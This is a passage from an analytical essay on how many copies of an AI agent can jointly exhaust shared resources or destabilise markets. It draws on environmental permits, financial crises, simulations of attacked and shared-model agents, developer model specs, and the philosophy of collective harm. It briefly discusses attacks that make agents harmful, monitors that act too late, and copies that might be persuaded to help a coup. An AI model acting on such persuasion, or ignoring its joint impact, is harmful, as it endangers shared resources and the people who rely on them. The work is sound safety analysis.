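The measurements and the model don't settle what is fair to a single farmer. Amounts that nobody can trace still add up, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's detectability measure, even though it seems harsh to refuse a farmer a permit over an amount that no instrument could detect.

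### Applying this to AI

Before releasing a model, a developer could assess the effects of its copies jointly, much as the Dutch government did for its nature reserves. It would estimate how many copies will use a resource and compare their combined use with what the resource can sustain. The European court's objection to averages would matter here. Suppose a million gardening agents share five reservoirs, each like the one in the earlier example, and each agent draws 100 litres a day. On average, 200,000 agents use each reservoir, exactly as many as its streams can supply. But if 400,000 of them live near one reservoir, it loses a net 20 million litres a day and runs dry in 500 days.

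The rule about future benefits also applies well to AI. A developer may expect that the next version of a model will waste less water, or that the city will build another pipeline. If it releases the extra copies first and the improvement comes late, the shortfall comes out of the reservoir. The Dutch rule against splitting a farm's expansion is relevant too, because a user who reaches the limit on one instance can start another. A limit that counts all of a user's instances together would prevent this, but it wouldn't address the combined effect of a million separate users.

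Environmental permits work because projects are few, slow and registered. A barn stays where it is for decades, so officials can calculate which hectares it affects and visit it if they have doubts. Dutch farmers who used the notification procedure had to give at least four weeks' notice. An AI instance, by contrast, can start, use a resource and finish within minutes, and nobody applies for permission to start one. The closest equivalents to an application are the release of the model and the opening of a customer's account, when nobody yet knows exactly what the instances will do.

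The Dutch floor of 0.005 mol is cautious for farms because the land around a nature reserve limits how many there can be. It would take about 86,000 sources, each just below the floor, to fill a critical load of 430 mol, and a million would deposit more than eleven times that load. Land doesn't limit the number of software instances, so a similar exemption for them could be reckless, even at one two-hundredth of the size the Dutch government proposed.

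Effects should be easier to trace to their source for AI agents than for air pollution, because investigators can check a database's logs instead of modeling the atmosphere. Disputes about amounts that can't be traced would be more likely over diffuse effects, such as the narrowing of research topics, because no log records how much each agent contributed.

Speed is probably the largest obstacle. The Dutch programme ran for almost four years before the court struck it down, and the referral to the European court alone took a year and five months. If the capacity to run AI agents kept growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, the rate Li estimated, it would be nearly 400 times as large after almost four years. An assessment made at a model's release would therefore need to state a maximum number of copies, and the developer would have to repeat the assessment before exceeding that number.

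## Finance: prudent firms and an unsafe system

At the reservoir and the Dutch nature reserves, anyone who obeys a stricter limit does less damage, but in finance, obeying a limit can add to the damage. A bank or fund that has exceeded its risk limit sells assets to get back within it, and its sales lower the price for every other firm that holds the same assets. If enough firms obey their limits at once, they can cause the losses they are trying to avoid.

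### A limit that forces everyone to sell

Many firms control their risk with a measure called value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on a bad day, such as the worst day in a hundred. When the estimate goes above a set amount, the firm has to sell assets.

Suppose a firm holds $1 billion of shares and won't risk losing more than $40 million on a bad day. In a calm market, a bad day means a 4% loss, so the firm is exactly at its limit. Then bad news lowers share prices by 5%, leaving the firm with $950 million of shares. Because prices have become more volatile, its model now estimates the loss on a bad day at 5%, or $47.5 million. To get back to $40 million, the firm has to sell $150 million of shares and keep $800 million.

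One firm's sale hardly affects a large market. But if a hundred firms have the same holdings and the same limit, together they sell $15 billion of shares. Suppose this lowers prices by another 4%. Each firm's remaining shares are then worth $768 million, and its model now predicts a 6% loss on a bad day. The firm is over its limit again and has to sell another $101 million, although there has been no further bad news.

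If every fall of 1% leads to sales that lower prices by a further *k*%, an initial fall of *d* grows to

*d*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *d*/(1 − *k*)

In the example, *k* is 0.8, so if it stays the same, the original 5% grows to a total of 25%. With *k* at 0.5 the total would be 10%, and with *k* at 1 or more the selling would never die out. The value of *k* depends on how many firms follow the rule.

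Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk limit. Prices were lower on average and more volatile with the limit.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) describes a later model in which the firms are indifferent to risk, so only the limit makes them cautious. While they have plenty of capital (money of their own to absorb losses), they make the market calmer than it would be without them. As losses use up the capital, the limit forces them to sell, volatility rises steeply, and even the prices of unrelated assets start to move together. A regulator who looked only at the good years would conclude that the limits worked well. The models show how this can happen, but not how often.

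Microprudential rules aim to keep each individual firm safe. The belief behind them is that a financial system is safe if every institution in it is safe, which Danielsson and colleagues describe as a fallacy of composition.

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) compare ordinary risk models to roulette, where the players' bets don't affect the wheel. They think a market in a crisis is more like poker, because each trader's result depends on what the others do. They also compare it to the Millennium Bridge, where the walkers and the bridge affected each other.

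### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s many large investors used portfolio insurance, a method meant to keep their losses below a chosen amount. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that they used computer models to calculate how much of a fund to keep in shares at each market price. As prices fell, the fund reduced its exposure to shares, usually by selling futures, contracts tied to the value of a share index.

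Take a fund worth $100 million that must not fall below $90 million. A simple version of the method keeps five dollars in shares for every dollar above that floor, so the fund starts with $50 million in shares. If share prices fall 10%, the fund loses $5 million and is only $5 million above the floor. It should now have $25 million in shares but still has $45 million, so it sells $20 million. This works as long as somebody will buy at close to the current price. If prices drop 20% before the fund can trade, it loses everything above the floor.

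Danielsson and Shin report that around $100 billion was in formal insurance programmes, about 3% of the stock market's value. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October 1987, share prices fell by around 10%. The insurers should have sold about $12 billion according to their models, but they had sold only about $4 billion. Carlson adds that some other traders expected the remaining sales and tried to sell first. On Monday 19 October, the S&P 500 share index fell about 20%.

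A week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal had already reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (quoted in Carlson).

But the crash isn't a good example of harm from a very large number of small actors. The ten largest sellers accounted for half the trading in futures, excluding professional market makers, and many of them provided portfolio insurance. Carlson also describes other causes. Investors had to find record amounts of cash to cover losses on their futures, and the trading systems were so overloaded that reports of completed trades arrived more than an hour late.

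What the crash does illustrate is a method that depends on other people not using it.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

On 7 and 8 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with mathematical models lost large sums, even though the market as a whole moved relatively little. The funds typically had several hundred positions. They bought shares they expected to do well and bet against a similar value of shares they expected to do badly, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them.

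Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that at least one large fund suddenly had to close its positions, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. It would have sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had bet against. Both kinds of trade moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Many of those funds cut their own risk in response, which added to the losses. On Friday much of the price movement reversed, but funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery. According to press reports, some funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

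The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If prices followed a normal distribution, even one such move would be practically impossible. It is far more likely that the risk models were wrong. A model based on past prices can easily miss, for example, how many other funds hold the same shares.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' accounts and called their explanation tentative. They tested it by simulating a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best. The simulated strategy suffered similar losses. Khandani and Lo (2011) returned to the question with transaction data. Their simulations pointed to a brief wave of forced trading on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily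 withdrew capital starting on 8 August.

### Two banks that fail together

The quantitative funds were diversified in the same way. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem in banking and shows that spreading money over more assets can make each bank safer but also make it more likely that many banks fail together.

In a made-up example, each of two banks has $100 million to invest and fails if it loses more than $30 million. The banks can invest in two assets, A and B, whose losses are independent. In a given year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%.

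| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One holds only A, the other only B | 10% | 1% |
| Both hold half A and half B | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Both hold 70% A and 30% B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| One holds 70% A and 30% B, the other the reverse | 1.9% | 1% |

If each bank holds a different asset, a bank fails whenever its asset loses value, and both fail only if both assets lose value. If the banks instead split their money evenly between the two assets, each can survive a 40% loss on one asset, because it loses only $20 million. But an 80% loss on either asset costs each bank $40 million, so both fail.

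Even splits therefore reduce the number of failures but nearly triple the chance of losing both banks. When the banks hold separate assets, there is an 18% chance that exactly one fails. Even splits are worse if losing both banks costs more than ten times as much as losing one, which is plausible if nobody else can lend to their customers.

The bottom two rows are the most useful for a regulator. Each bank is as safe in one row as in the other, so inspecting the banks separately would give the same result for both rows. But the chance of losing both banks is nearly twice as high when they favour the same asset. A regulator who compared the banks could ask one of them to favour the other asset, which would not make that bank less safe.

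### Rules for the whole system

*Systemic risk and individual risk* describes regulation before the global financial crisis as purely microprudential. Regulators have since added macroprudential rules, which are meant to keep the whole financial system safe.

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and checks whether a bank would survive it. A system-wide stress test also adds up what the firms would do in response. Suppose 50 firms each plan to raise cash by selling $1 billion of the same bonds. Each plan looks reasonable, but if buyers can absorb only $20 billion, the plans can't all work.

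A supervisor can also run a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works backwards to what could cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that this is especially important for AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

Regulators can also require banks to build up extra capital during booms and let them use it in a downturn. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and $10 million of capital, and the rule requires capital of at least 10% of loans. If the bank loses $2 million on its loans, it has $8 million of capital and $98 million of loans. To meet the 10% rule again, it would have to reduce its loans to $80 million, just when other banks are doing the same. If the regulator lowers the requirement to 8%, the bank doesn't have to reduce its loans any further.

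Regulators sometimes relaxed rules in an emergency before doing so became a standard tool. Danielsson and Shin report that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, UK authorities suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks. The test required each insurer to show that it could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market, and insurers that failed it might have had to sell shares.

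This is the opposite of the Dutch nitrogen programme, which became stricter as the allowance ran out. Farms comply with a stricter limit by emitting less, but banks may comply by selling assets. Before tightening a limit in an emergency, an AI developer should therefore work out what the agents would do to comply. Ordering a million trading agents to halve their holdings at once, for example, could start a crash.

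The largest banks face a surcharge, an additional capital requirement that reflects the damage their failure would do to others. The surcharge makes sense for a bank with a trillion dollars of assets. But a thousand small banks with the same investments could do similar damage by failing together, and a surcharge based on size would miss them. A rule based on the size of each agent would likewise miss many small AI agents running on one model.

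Trading halts act directly on the whole market. After the 1987 crash, exchanges developed rules for pausing trading during rapid sell-offs, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. US exchanges now pause share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Exchanges can halt trading without knowing who is selling or why, but the prospect of a halt can make people sell sooner. Carlson describes how rumours of a closure on 19 October 1987 led to more sales, reportedly because traders feared they would be unable to sell later.

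### When agents share a model

Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve system, study what happens when many AI agents depend on one model. Their paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not the Fed's.

They simulated customer-service agents that can take actions with financial consequences. In about 3% of sessions, an attack makes an agent much more likely to do harm and makes the losses harder to recover. Nagaraj and Lee then calculated how much money a company would have to set aside to cover the recoverable losses with 99% confidence:

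| Agents | Reserve per agent | Reserve for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | about $39,000 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 | about $200,000 |

The average loss is $59 per agent whether or not the agents share a model. Independent agents have bad sessions at different times, so money set aside for one can cover another's losses. When agents share a model, many bad sessions happen together, and the company needs about five times as much in reserve. Adding agents doesn't remove this shared risk, so the reserve needed per agent can't fall below a certain level. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters for illustration, and the dollar amounts aren't estimates for any real company.

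The paper's more ambitious claim concerns harm that nobody can undo, such as a payment the company can't recall. Suppose these errors occur in 0.59% of sessions and cost at least $50,000 each. In the worst 1% of sessions, the average loss is then at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $30,000. If the company can tolerate an average of only $2,500 in those sessions, it has to prevent irreversible errors, for instance by taking away the agents' ability to make such payments, because getting better at catching and reversing other errors won't bring the average down far enough. In the paper's example, the cheapest acceptable solution prevents about 99% of the irreversible errors.

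This follows from the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action. But in the simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they checked. If a person has to approve every large payment before it goes out, that approval is both review and prevention. So the theorem depends partly on what counts as prevention, but it does rule out relying on a monitor that raises the alarm after the money has gone.

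Nagaraj and Lee conclude that, for a whole population of agents, only prevention or removing what the agents have in common lowers the floor. They recommend limiting, before something goes wrong, how much the financial system depends on any one model. They also argue that firms left to themselves will spend too little on prevention, since part of the benefit goes to others.

### When agents share a rule

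Kohli, an independent researcher, reached a different conclusion about model providers in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026). Kohli simulated AI agents that manage investments for large numbers of clients. Each agent forms an opinion about which shares to hold, checks its client's risk and trades. The simulated market has 20 large US companies and is based on their real returns from 1990 to 2022.

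The simulation starts from how alike the agents' opinions are. For a very large population, Kohli calculates the effective number of decision-makers as

*n* = 1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from each client's own circumstances. Kohli sets it at 0.4. Of the remaining variation, a share *ρ* is common to all models, and Kohli sets this at 0.48, based on the trading study by Ross and colleagues. *H* is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. It is 0.66 because one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

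These values give an *n* of about 2.0. If clients were spread evenly over an unlimited number of providers, *H* would be close to zero, but *n* would still be only 3.5, because different models have so much in common.

One might expect two effective decision-makers to be very dangerous for the market. To find out, Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the share index down over five days, and took the level that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. With agents managing 5% of the market, this tail loss was about 1.4%. Kohli then tried several changes:

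| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | no measurable effect |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% lower |
| Risk rules that vary between agents | 52% lower |
| A brake on the agents' total trading | 35% lower |
| Spread trades, varied rules and the brake together | 63% lower |

More providers didn't help because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. An agent that dislikes one company sells that company's shares and buys another's, so even a widely shared opinion causes little selling across the market. The risk rules make agents sell shares in general. Half of the simulated agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% do so after their client has lost a certain amount. When prices fall sharply, these rules take effect for many clients at once, whichever provider's model they use.

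If every agent sells when volatility reaches 20%, they all sell at once, but varying the trigger between 15% and 25% across agents spreads out the sales. In further tests, varying the trigger worked very well for rules based on volatility, while slower trading worked better for rules based on losses. Once the agents' trading had passed 20% of a normal day's volume, the brake capped it at 10%. The brake was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two changes. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients from the three changes together.

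Adding random variation to the agents' opinions, on the other hand, made things worse. At the highest setting, the agents traded about ten times as much and the tail loss rose by 12%. Random numbers had helped Ezaki and colleagues' agents divide their jobs between two servers because the only problem there was that the agents all made the same choice. In Kohli's market, the damaging sales came from the risk rules, which the random variation did not change.

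Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by nearly nine percentage points. The three changes reduced the extra fall to about 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. In the 2008 replay, the agents didn't deepen the final low, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached the bottom.

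The danger would be hard to notice in normal times. Even when agents managed 15% of the market, its yearly volatility was 19.7%, compared with 19.5% without them.

### Why the conclusions differ

Nagaraj and Lee want less dependence on any one model, while Kohli finds that adding providers does not reduce market-wide selling. They differ mainly because they study different kinds of harm.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the harm begins with agents' errors, and agents that share a model tend to make errors together. Truly independent models would spread the errors out. In Kohli's main simulation, no agent makes an error. Each one sells to protect its client from further losses, as a careful human adviser might, and the harm comes from so many selling at once. An agent running on another company's model would also sell if it had the same risk rule.

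Kohli tested errors separately by giving agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. When only one provider's agents had this view, they lowered the index by about 1.05% if the provider had 80% of the clients, but by only 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. So having more providers helps against a fault in one model, much as Nagaraj and Lee would expect. When every provider's agents had the false view, the index fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% however the clients were divided.

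Nagaraj and Lee accept that agents can move together without sharing a model. If agents defer to one another more under stress, they gain a common source of risk that using different models doesn't remove. This mechanism differs from Kohli's risk rules, but Nagaraj and Lee agree with Kohli that a variety of models isn't enough.

They also differ on whether it is possible to act in time. In Kohli's market, slower trading and a brake can work because a sale can wait until the next day and prices can recover, as many did on 10 August 2007. Neither measure helps once a payment has gone out and cannot be recalled.

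Both results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. Kohli chose how many agents have risk rules and gave the agents opinions that mostly favour one share over another. If a new model persuaded most clients to leave the stock market, the number of providers would matter much more. Nagaraj and Lee assumed that agents with a shared model have a strong common source of failure. The researchers could not check their assumptions against records of real agents' trades. Kohli says such data don't yet exist at scale.

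### Do AI agents herd?

Financial authorities have already warned about this kind of risk. Kohli lists the Bank of England and the International Organization of Securities Commissions among the supervisors that have identified herding and concentration as ways AI could threaten financial stability. Both did so in 2025. The International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had done so in 2024.

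But some experiments suggest that AI agents herd less than people. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents relied mostly on their own information and followed others less often than people did. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders generally kept prices close to an asset's true value and produced weaker bubbles than people usually do. However, their final results were more alike than people's.

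These findings are more compatible with the warnings than they seem, because agents can act alike without herding. Suppose ten traders each receive a private hint about a company. If the first two buy, a person with an unfavorable hint may ignore it and buy too, which is herding. An agent that trusts its own hint will sell. But if all ten traders are agents that read the same bad news and interpret it the same way, they will all sell without copying one another. Training agents to think for themselves doesn't prevent this. In Ezaki and colleagues' traffic experiment, agents crowded onto one road without seeing one another's choices.

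Agents can also copy what they read. The survey mentions a study in which models adopted analysts' ratings in their prompts, and a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and produced bubbles. Measures of herding exist for human investors, but the survey found no study applying them to AI agents trading in live markets.

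## Asking each instance to count its copies

Ten traders deciding independently can still sell at the same time, so better individual judgement may not prevent the damage. Before selling, each agent could instead consider what would happen if every copy in its position sold too. It would then be choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, on the assumption that all the copies follow it.

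### A penalty on the shared policy

The impact penalties described earlier compare two worlds that differ only in what one agent does. For a policy, the two worlds have to differ in what all the copies do. If *π* is the policy, *N* is the number of copies and ∅ is the policy of doing nothing, the joint impact is

*R*(*π*) = the distance between the world where all *N* copies follow *π* and the world where all *N* follow ∅

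Each copy then follows the policy with the highest value of

*J*(*π*) = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) − *μR*(*π*)

*u*₁ is how well the first copy does its task, and the other *u* terms are the same for the remaining copies. As in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, *μ* is the weight given to impact. Each copy has to add up the benefits as well as the harm, because a copy that weighed the damage done by a million agents against the benefit to one household would hardly ever act.

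Suppose ten copies share a server that can answer six requests at once and crashes if more arrive. Each answered request is worth 1 point. Let *R* be 1 if the server crashes and 0 if it doesn't, and set *μ* to 20.

If all ten send a request, the server crashes. As with the overloaded database, each copy's own impact is zero whether the others are on or off. The joint impact is 1, because the server crashes with ten requests and stays up with none. "Everyone sends" therefore scores −20, so the copies reject it.

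The same comparison solves the problem in the other cases. At the reservoir, if every instance draws 100 litres, their joint impact is 100 million litres a day. In the asteroid example, Alice and Bob do different things, but both follow the policy of outputting the coordinate they were asked for. Their joint impact is a hit, which neither had on its own.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic comes fairly close to asking for this kind of reasoning. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious professional would do and then adjust for the ways its situation differs from a person's. One difference is scale, since Claude's instances deal with so many people. Another is that copies of one model generation have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake compounds.

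Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic also suggests that it treat its response as a policy, by imagining all the people who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be best for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer wouldn't help them much.

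Imagining the full range of people who might send a message accounts for the mix of senders but not the number of copies. If, in every thousand senders, 999 each gain 1 point from an answer and one uses it to do 100 points of harm, the net benefit is 899 points for a thousand senders and 899,000 for a million, so answering is right in both cases. In the reservoir example, drawing 100 litres each is fine for 200,000 copies but disastrous for a million. A copy that imagined the full range of households asking for water would find nearly all of them harmless and would still draw too much.

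Another passage in the constitution describes something closer to a threshold effect. Illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as those people could have. One soldier's refusal rarely stops a coup, but a million copies refusing together might. The correlation between copies is useful here only if they judge correctly, because an argument that persuades one copy to help with a coup will probably persuade others too.

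In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published instructions for its models, OpenAI (2025) told them not to avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", might shut out some viewpoints from public life. This is a policy-level test, because one refusal to discuss a subject has almost no effect on public debate.

The same version's rules on side effects deal with one task at a time. The model agrees with its user on a scope, which can include a maximum cost and must include a time after which it stops. It prefers reversible steps that disturb other people as little as possible. It must hold any sub-agents to the same scope, which helps prevent a limited agent from building an unlimited one. These rules don't account for the combined effects of agents working for different users.

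OpenAI also has a reason not to let each instance decide what is good for everyone. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of society's good, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. A gardening agent that drew 20 litres when its user had asked for 100 would be doing something similar on a small scale. One can reply that OpenAI already asks models to limit their effects on people other than the user, including the neighbours who need the reservoir.

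In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The company wanted models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the values, minimizing harm, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Those consequences are close to the joint impact if "a model" means all its instances together, but if it means one instance in one conversation, each copy at the reservoir still counts only its own 100 litres.

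The update also changed the control of side effects from a rule that nobody can override to one that users can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. In principle, though, unless a higher rule forbade it, a household could tell its agent not to worry about the reservoir. The rule is therefore a weak protection for a shared resource, because any user can switch it off.

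### The harmless torturers

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an act can be wrong when it makes no noticeable difference. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example. A thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the current by one notch on each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel a single notch, but after a thousand notches they are all in severe pain. Each torturer can truthfully say that no victim would have noticed if he had not pressed his button.

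Parfit concluded that the torturers act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody perceptibly can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He applied the same idea to overdetermination, as when two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference alone, but together they kill the victim.

To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit limited the responsible group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rule works for the two killers. It doesn't identify a single group in the case of the ten copies and the server, because any four copies could have prevented the crash by not sending. The joint-impact formula doesn't require choosing among these groups, because it compares the outcome when all ten copies send with the outcome when none do.

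Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to explain such cases without judging acts as sets. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who buys one chicken probably changes nothing, but has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is one more chicken ordered, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as it sold. Kagan argued that the torturers' case is similar. If a victim reports mild pain at the start and agony at the end, the report must change at some notch, so each torturer risks being the one who changes it.

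In the server example, whether Kagan's argument gives a copy a reason to hold back depends heavily on what the copy knows. If it considers any number of other requests from zero to nine equally likely, it has a one in ten chance of sending the seventh request and causing the crash. The expected loss of 2 points is more than the 0.6 points it can expect to gain from getting an answer, so it should hold back. If it learns that all nine others are sending, the expected loss falls to zero and the argument no longer gives it a reason to hold back, even though the copies are overloading the server.

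Julia Nefsky's reply, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), disputes the claim about the torturers. The line between mild and severe pain is vague, and a victim may describe the pain differently at some notch although it hasn't become worse there. So there may be no particular notch that causes the harm. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help to prevent a harm even if it makes no difference to whether the harm happens. Roughly, it can help as long as the harm might still come about partly because too few people act that way. Under this account, a copy at the reservoir has a reason to draw less even if it doesn't know exactly how many others there are, though the account doesn't specify how much less.

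In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson makes the more practical objection that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers may not respond to small changes in demand. A customer may therefore have a far smaller chance of affecting production than the average suggests, and the expected effect of one purchase can be close to zero.

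Whether a server has this kind of slack depends partly on how alike the copies act. In the earlier case, 400,000 copies use four-fifths of a server's capacity on average. Suppose that an overload disconnects them all. If the copies are independent, one extra request has practically no chance of causing an overload, as Budolfson would expect. If they have a correlation of 0.01 and the load is roughly normally distributed, the chance is about one in 43,000. Since an overload disconnects 400,000 copies, the extra request is expected to cause about nine disconnections, so Kagan's argument works rather well.

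The question "What if everybody did that?" has more force for an AI instance than for a person. People often answer that everybody won't, which is fair because other people make up their own minds. That answer is much weaker for an instance, because copies with the same weights and instructions probably will do the same. It is weaker still for a developer, which chooses for all the copies when it trains them. The developer could work out the policy once instead of leaving each instance to repeat the calculation.

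### What an instance doesn't know

A copy that knows the streams bring in 20 million litres a day can divide that by the number of copies, *N*, but someone still has to supply *N*. If the copies assume there are 500,000 of them when there are a million, each will draw 40 litres a day instead of 20, and the reservoir will run dry in 500 days. Assuming ten million would be safer, but the copies would then use only a tenth of the water they could take without draining the reservoir.

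An instance has little information from which to estimate how many copies are running. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside that interaction. The developer could put the number in the prompt, but it would go out of date as people started more copies. Knowing the number may not be enough, since two of the models in the nine-agent server experiment did no better on average when told how many agents were competing.

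Each instance also has to count only the instances that draw on the same resource. A million copies may be running, but perhaps only three have been asked to email a particular plumber for a quote, and a copy that assumed a million emails would refuse a harmless task. Counting only exact duplicates, however, might leave out instances that have a slightly different prompt or run an older version of the model, which could be drawing on the same resource.

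Other companies' models cause a more serious problem. Suppose two companies each have 600,000 copies using the public database, each group sends 60,000 requests a second, and the server can answer only 50,000. If the first company's copies all stopped, the second company's would still overload the server, so the formula gives the first group a joint impact of zero. It gives the second group zero for the same reason. The formula therefore handles overdetermination between copies of one model but not between companies. To fix this, the comparison would have to include both groups, even though neither company controls the other's model.

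### Multiplying every act by a million

An agent that multiplies every act by a million can still be useful for most tasks, as long as it multiplies the benefits as well as the harms. A million agents that each correct one person's spelling do a million times as much good and a million times as much harm as one agent, so the number of copies doesn't affect the choice. The number matters when the harm grows faster than the benefits, as it does near a threshold.

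The objection is more serious for an impact limit of the original kind. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-grained measure can't exceed 1, so a weight of 1,000 is enough to stop a single AI whose task is worth at most 1 point. A million copies can together earn up to a million points. If the weight stays at 1,000, the penalty can't exceed 1,000 points, so the points for watering the gardens outweigh it and the copies may empty the reservoir.

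If the developer raised the weight to a billion to keep the combined impact below 0.001, even the safe allowance of 20 litres would fail. When a million copies each draw that amount, the water level falls by two centimetres a day compared with a world where they draw nothing. If the reservoir is already full, the river below it loses the same amount of water instead. The recorded level is certain to change, so the measure treats sustainable watering much like emptying the reservoir.

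Agents that serve a million households change the world noticeably, so a limit on their total impact has to distinguish acceptable changes from harmful ones. Low impact originally appealed to designers because it might let them avoid making that distinction. With so many agents, they probably can't avoid it if they want the agents to be useful.

### When everyone should do something different

Even a copy that knows *N* and the capacity exactly can have trouble finding a good policy. The ten copies at the small server have identical information, so under a fixed rule either all of them send a request or none does. The first policy crashes the server and the second leaves it idle. They can do better if each copy decides at random:

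| Common policy | Average requests answered | Chance of a crash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends | 0 | 100% | −20 |
| Nobody sends | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Each copy sends with a chance of one in three | 3.2 | 2% | 2.8 |
| A coordinator chooses six copies | 6 | 0% | 6 |

The random policy treats all the copies alike and needs no communication, but it achieves less than half of what a coordinator could. The gap closes as the population grows. With a million copies and room for 600,000 requests, each copy could send a request with probability 59.7%. The copies would send 597,000 requests on average, with a standard deviation of about 490, so they would use nearly all the capacity and almost never exceed it.

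In the two-road game, *N* drivers who each choose one of the roads with probability *q* have an expected average trip, in minutes, of

60 + 160(*q* − ½)² + 160*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*

The middle term is the time lost by favouring one road, and the last is the time lost to chance imbalances. With 50 drivers flipping fair coins, chance adds 0.8 minutes to the ideal 60, whereas the agents that had received the warning lost 35 minutes. With a million drivers, chance would add a few thousandths of a second.

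Those agents had been thinking about one another. Ezaki and colleagues examined 2,750 of the reasons that warned agents gave in one run, and 89% mentioned other drivers switching roads or causing congestion. Stated reasons may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, but in these the agents were mostly predicting what the other drivers would do. A policy-level question would have been what happens if all the agents reason this way.

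The similar question Piatti and colleagues asked their agents suits a fishery, where the same moderate catch is a good policy for everyone. On the roads, an agent needs a source of randomness that the others don't share, such as the private numbers in the two-server experiment. Programmers already do this by adding a random delay, called jitter, before software resends a failed request.

Written instructions, by contrast, tend to make copies act more alike. OpenAI counts reduced variation across similar prompts as an advantage of specific rules. Predictable behaviour is valuable when there is one right answer, and it makes the model's mistakes easier for users to spot. But on a crowded road, a rule that makes every copy choose the same route is worse than no rule.

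Randomness is dangerous, however, when a single copy can do the harm alone. Suppose each of a million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. The chance that at least one helps is 63%. For a request like that, the best shared policy is for every copy to refuse every time.

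## Checks on the total

A copy can't work out a good policy if it doesn't know how many other copies there are or how much a resource can bear. The resource's owner, the model's developer or a regulator may be able to find out, and can then act on the total directly. Such measures are aggregate checks, and they differ mainly in who can take them and how soon:

| Aggregate check | What someone measures | Who can act | When |
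|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a fixed total into shares | what the resource can bear and what each user takes | its owner or a regulator | before anyone uses it |
| Keep a running account of small effects | the sum so far | whoever grants each request | before each action |
| Look for patterns across conversations | how people use a model | the developer | after the event |
| Slow or stop activity | the load, or how fast it changes | the operator of the service | within seconds |
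| Test groups of copies | how a group behaves | the developer or an outside tester | before release |

### A daily limit for a polluted river

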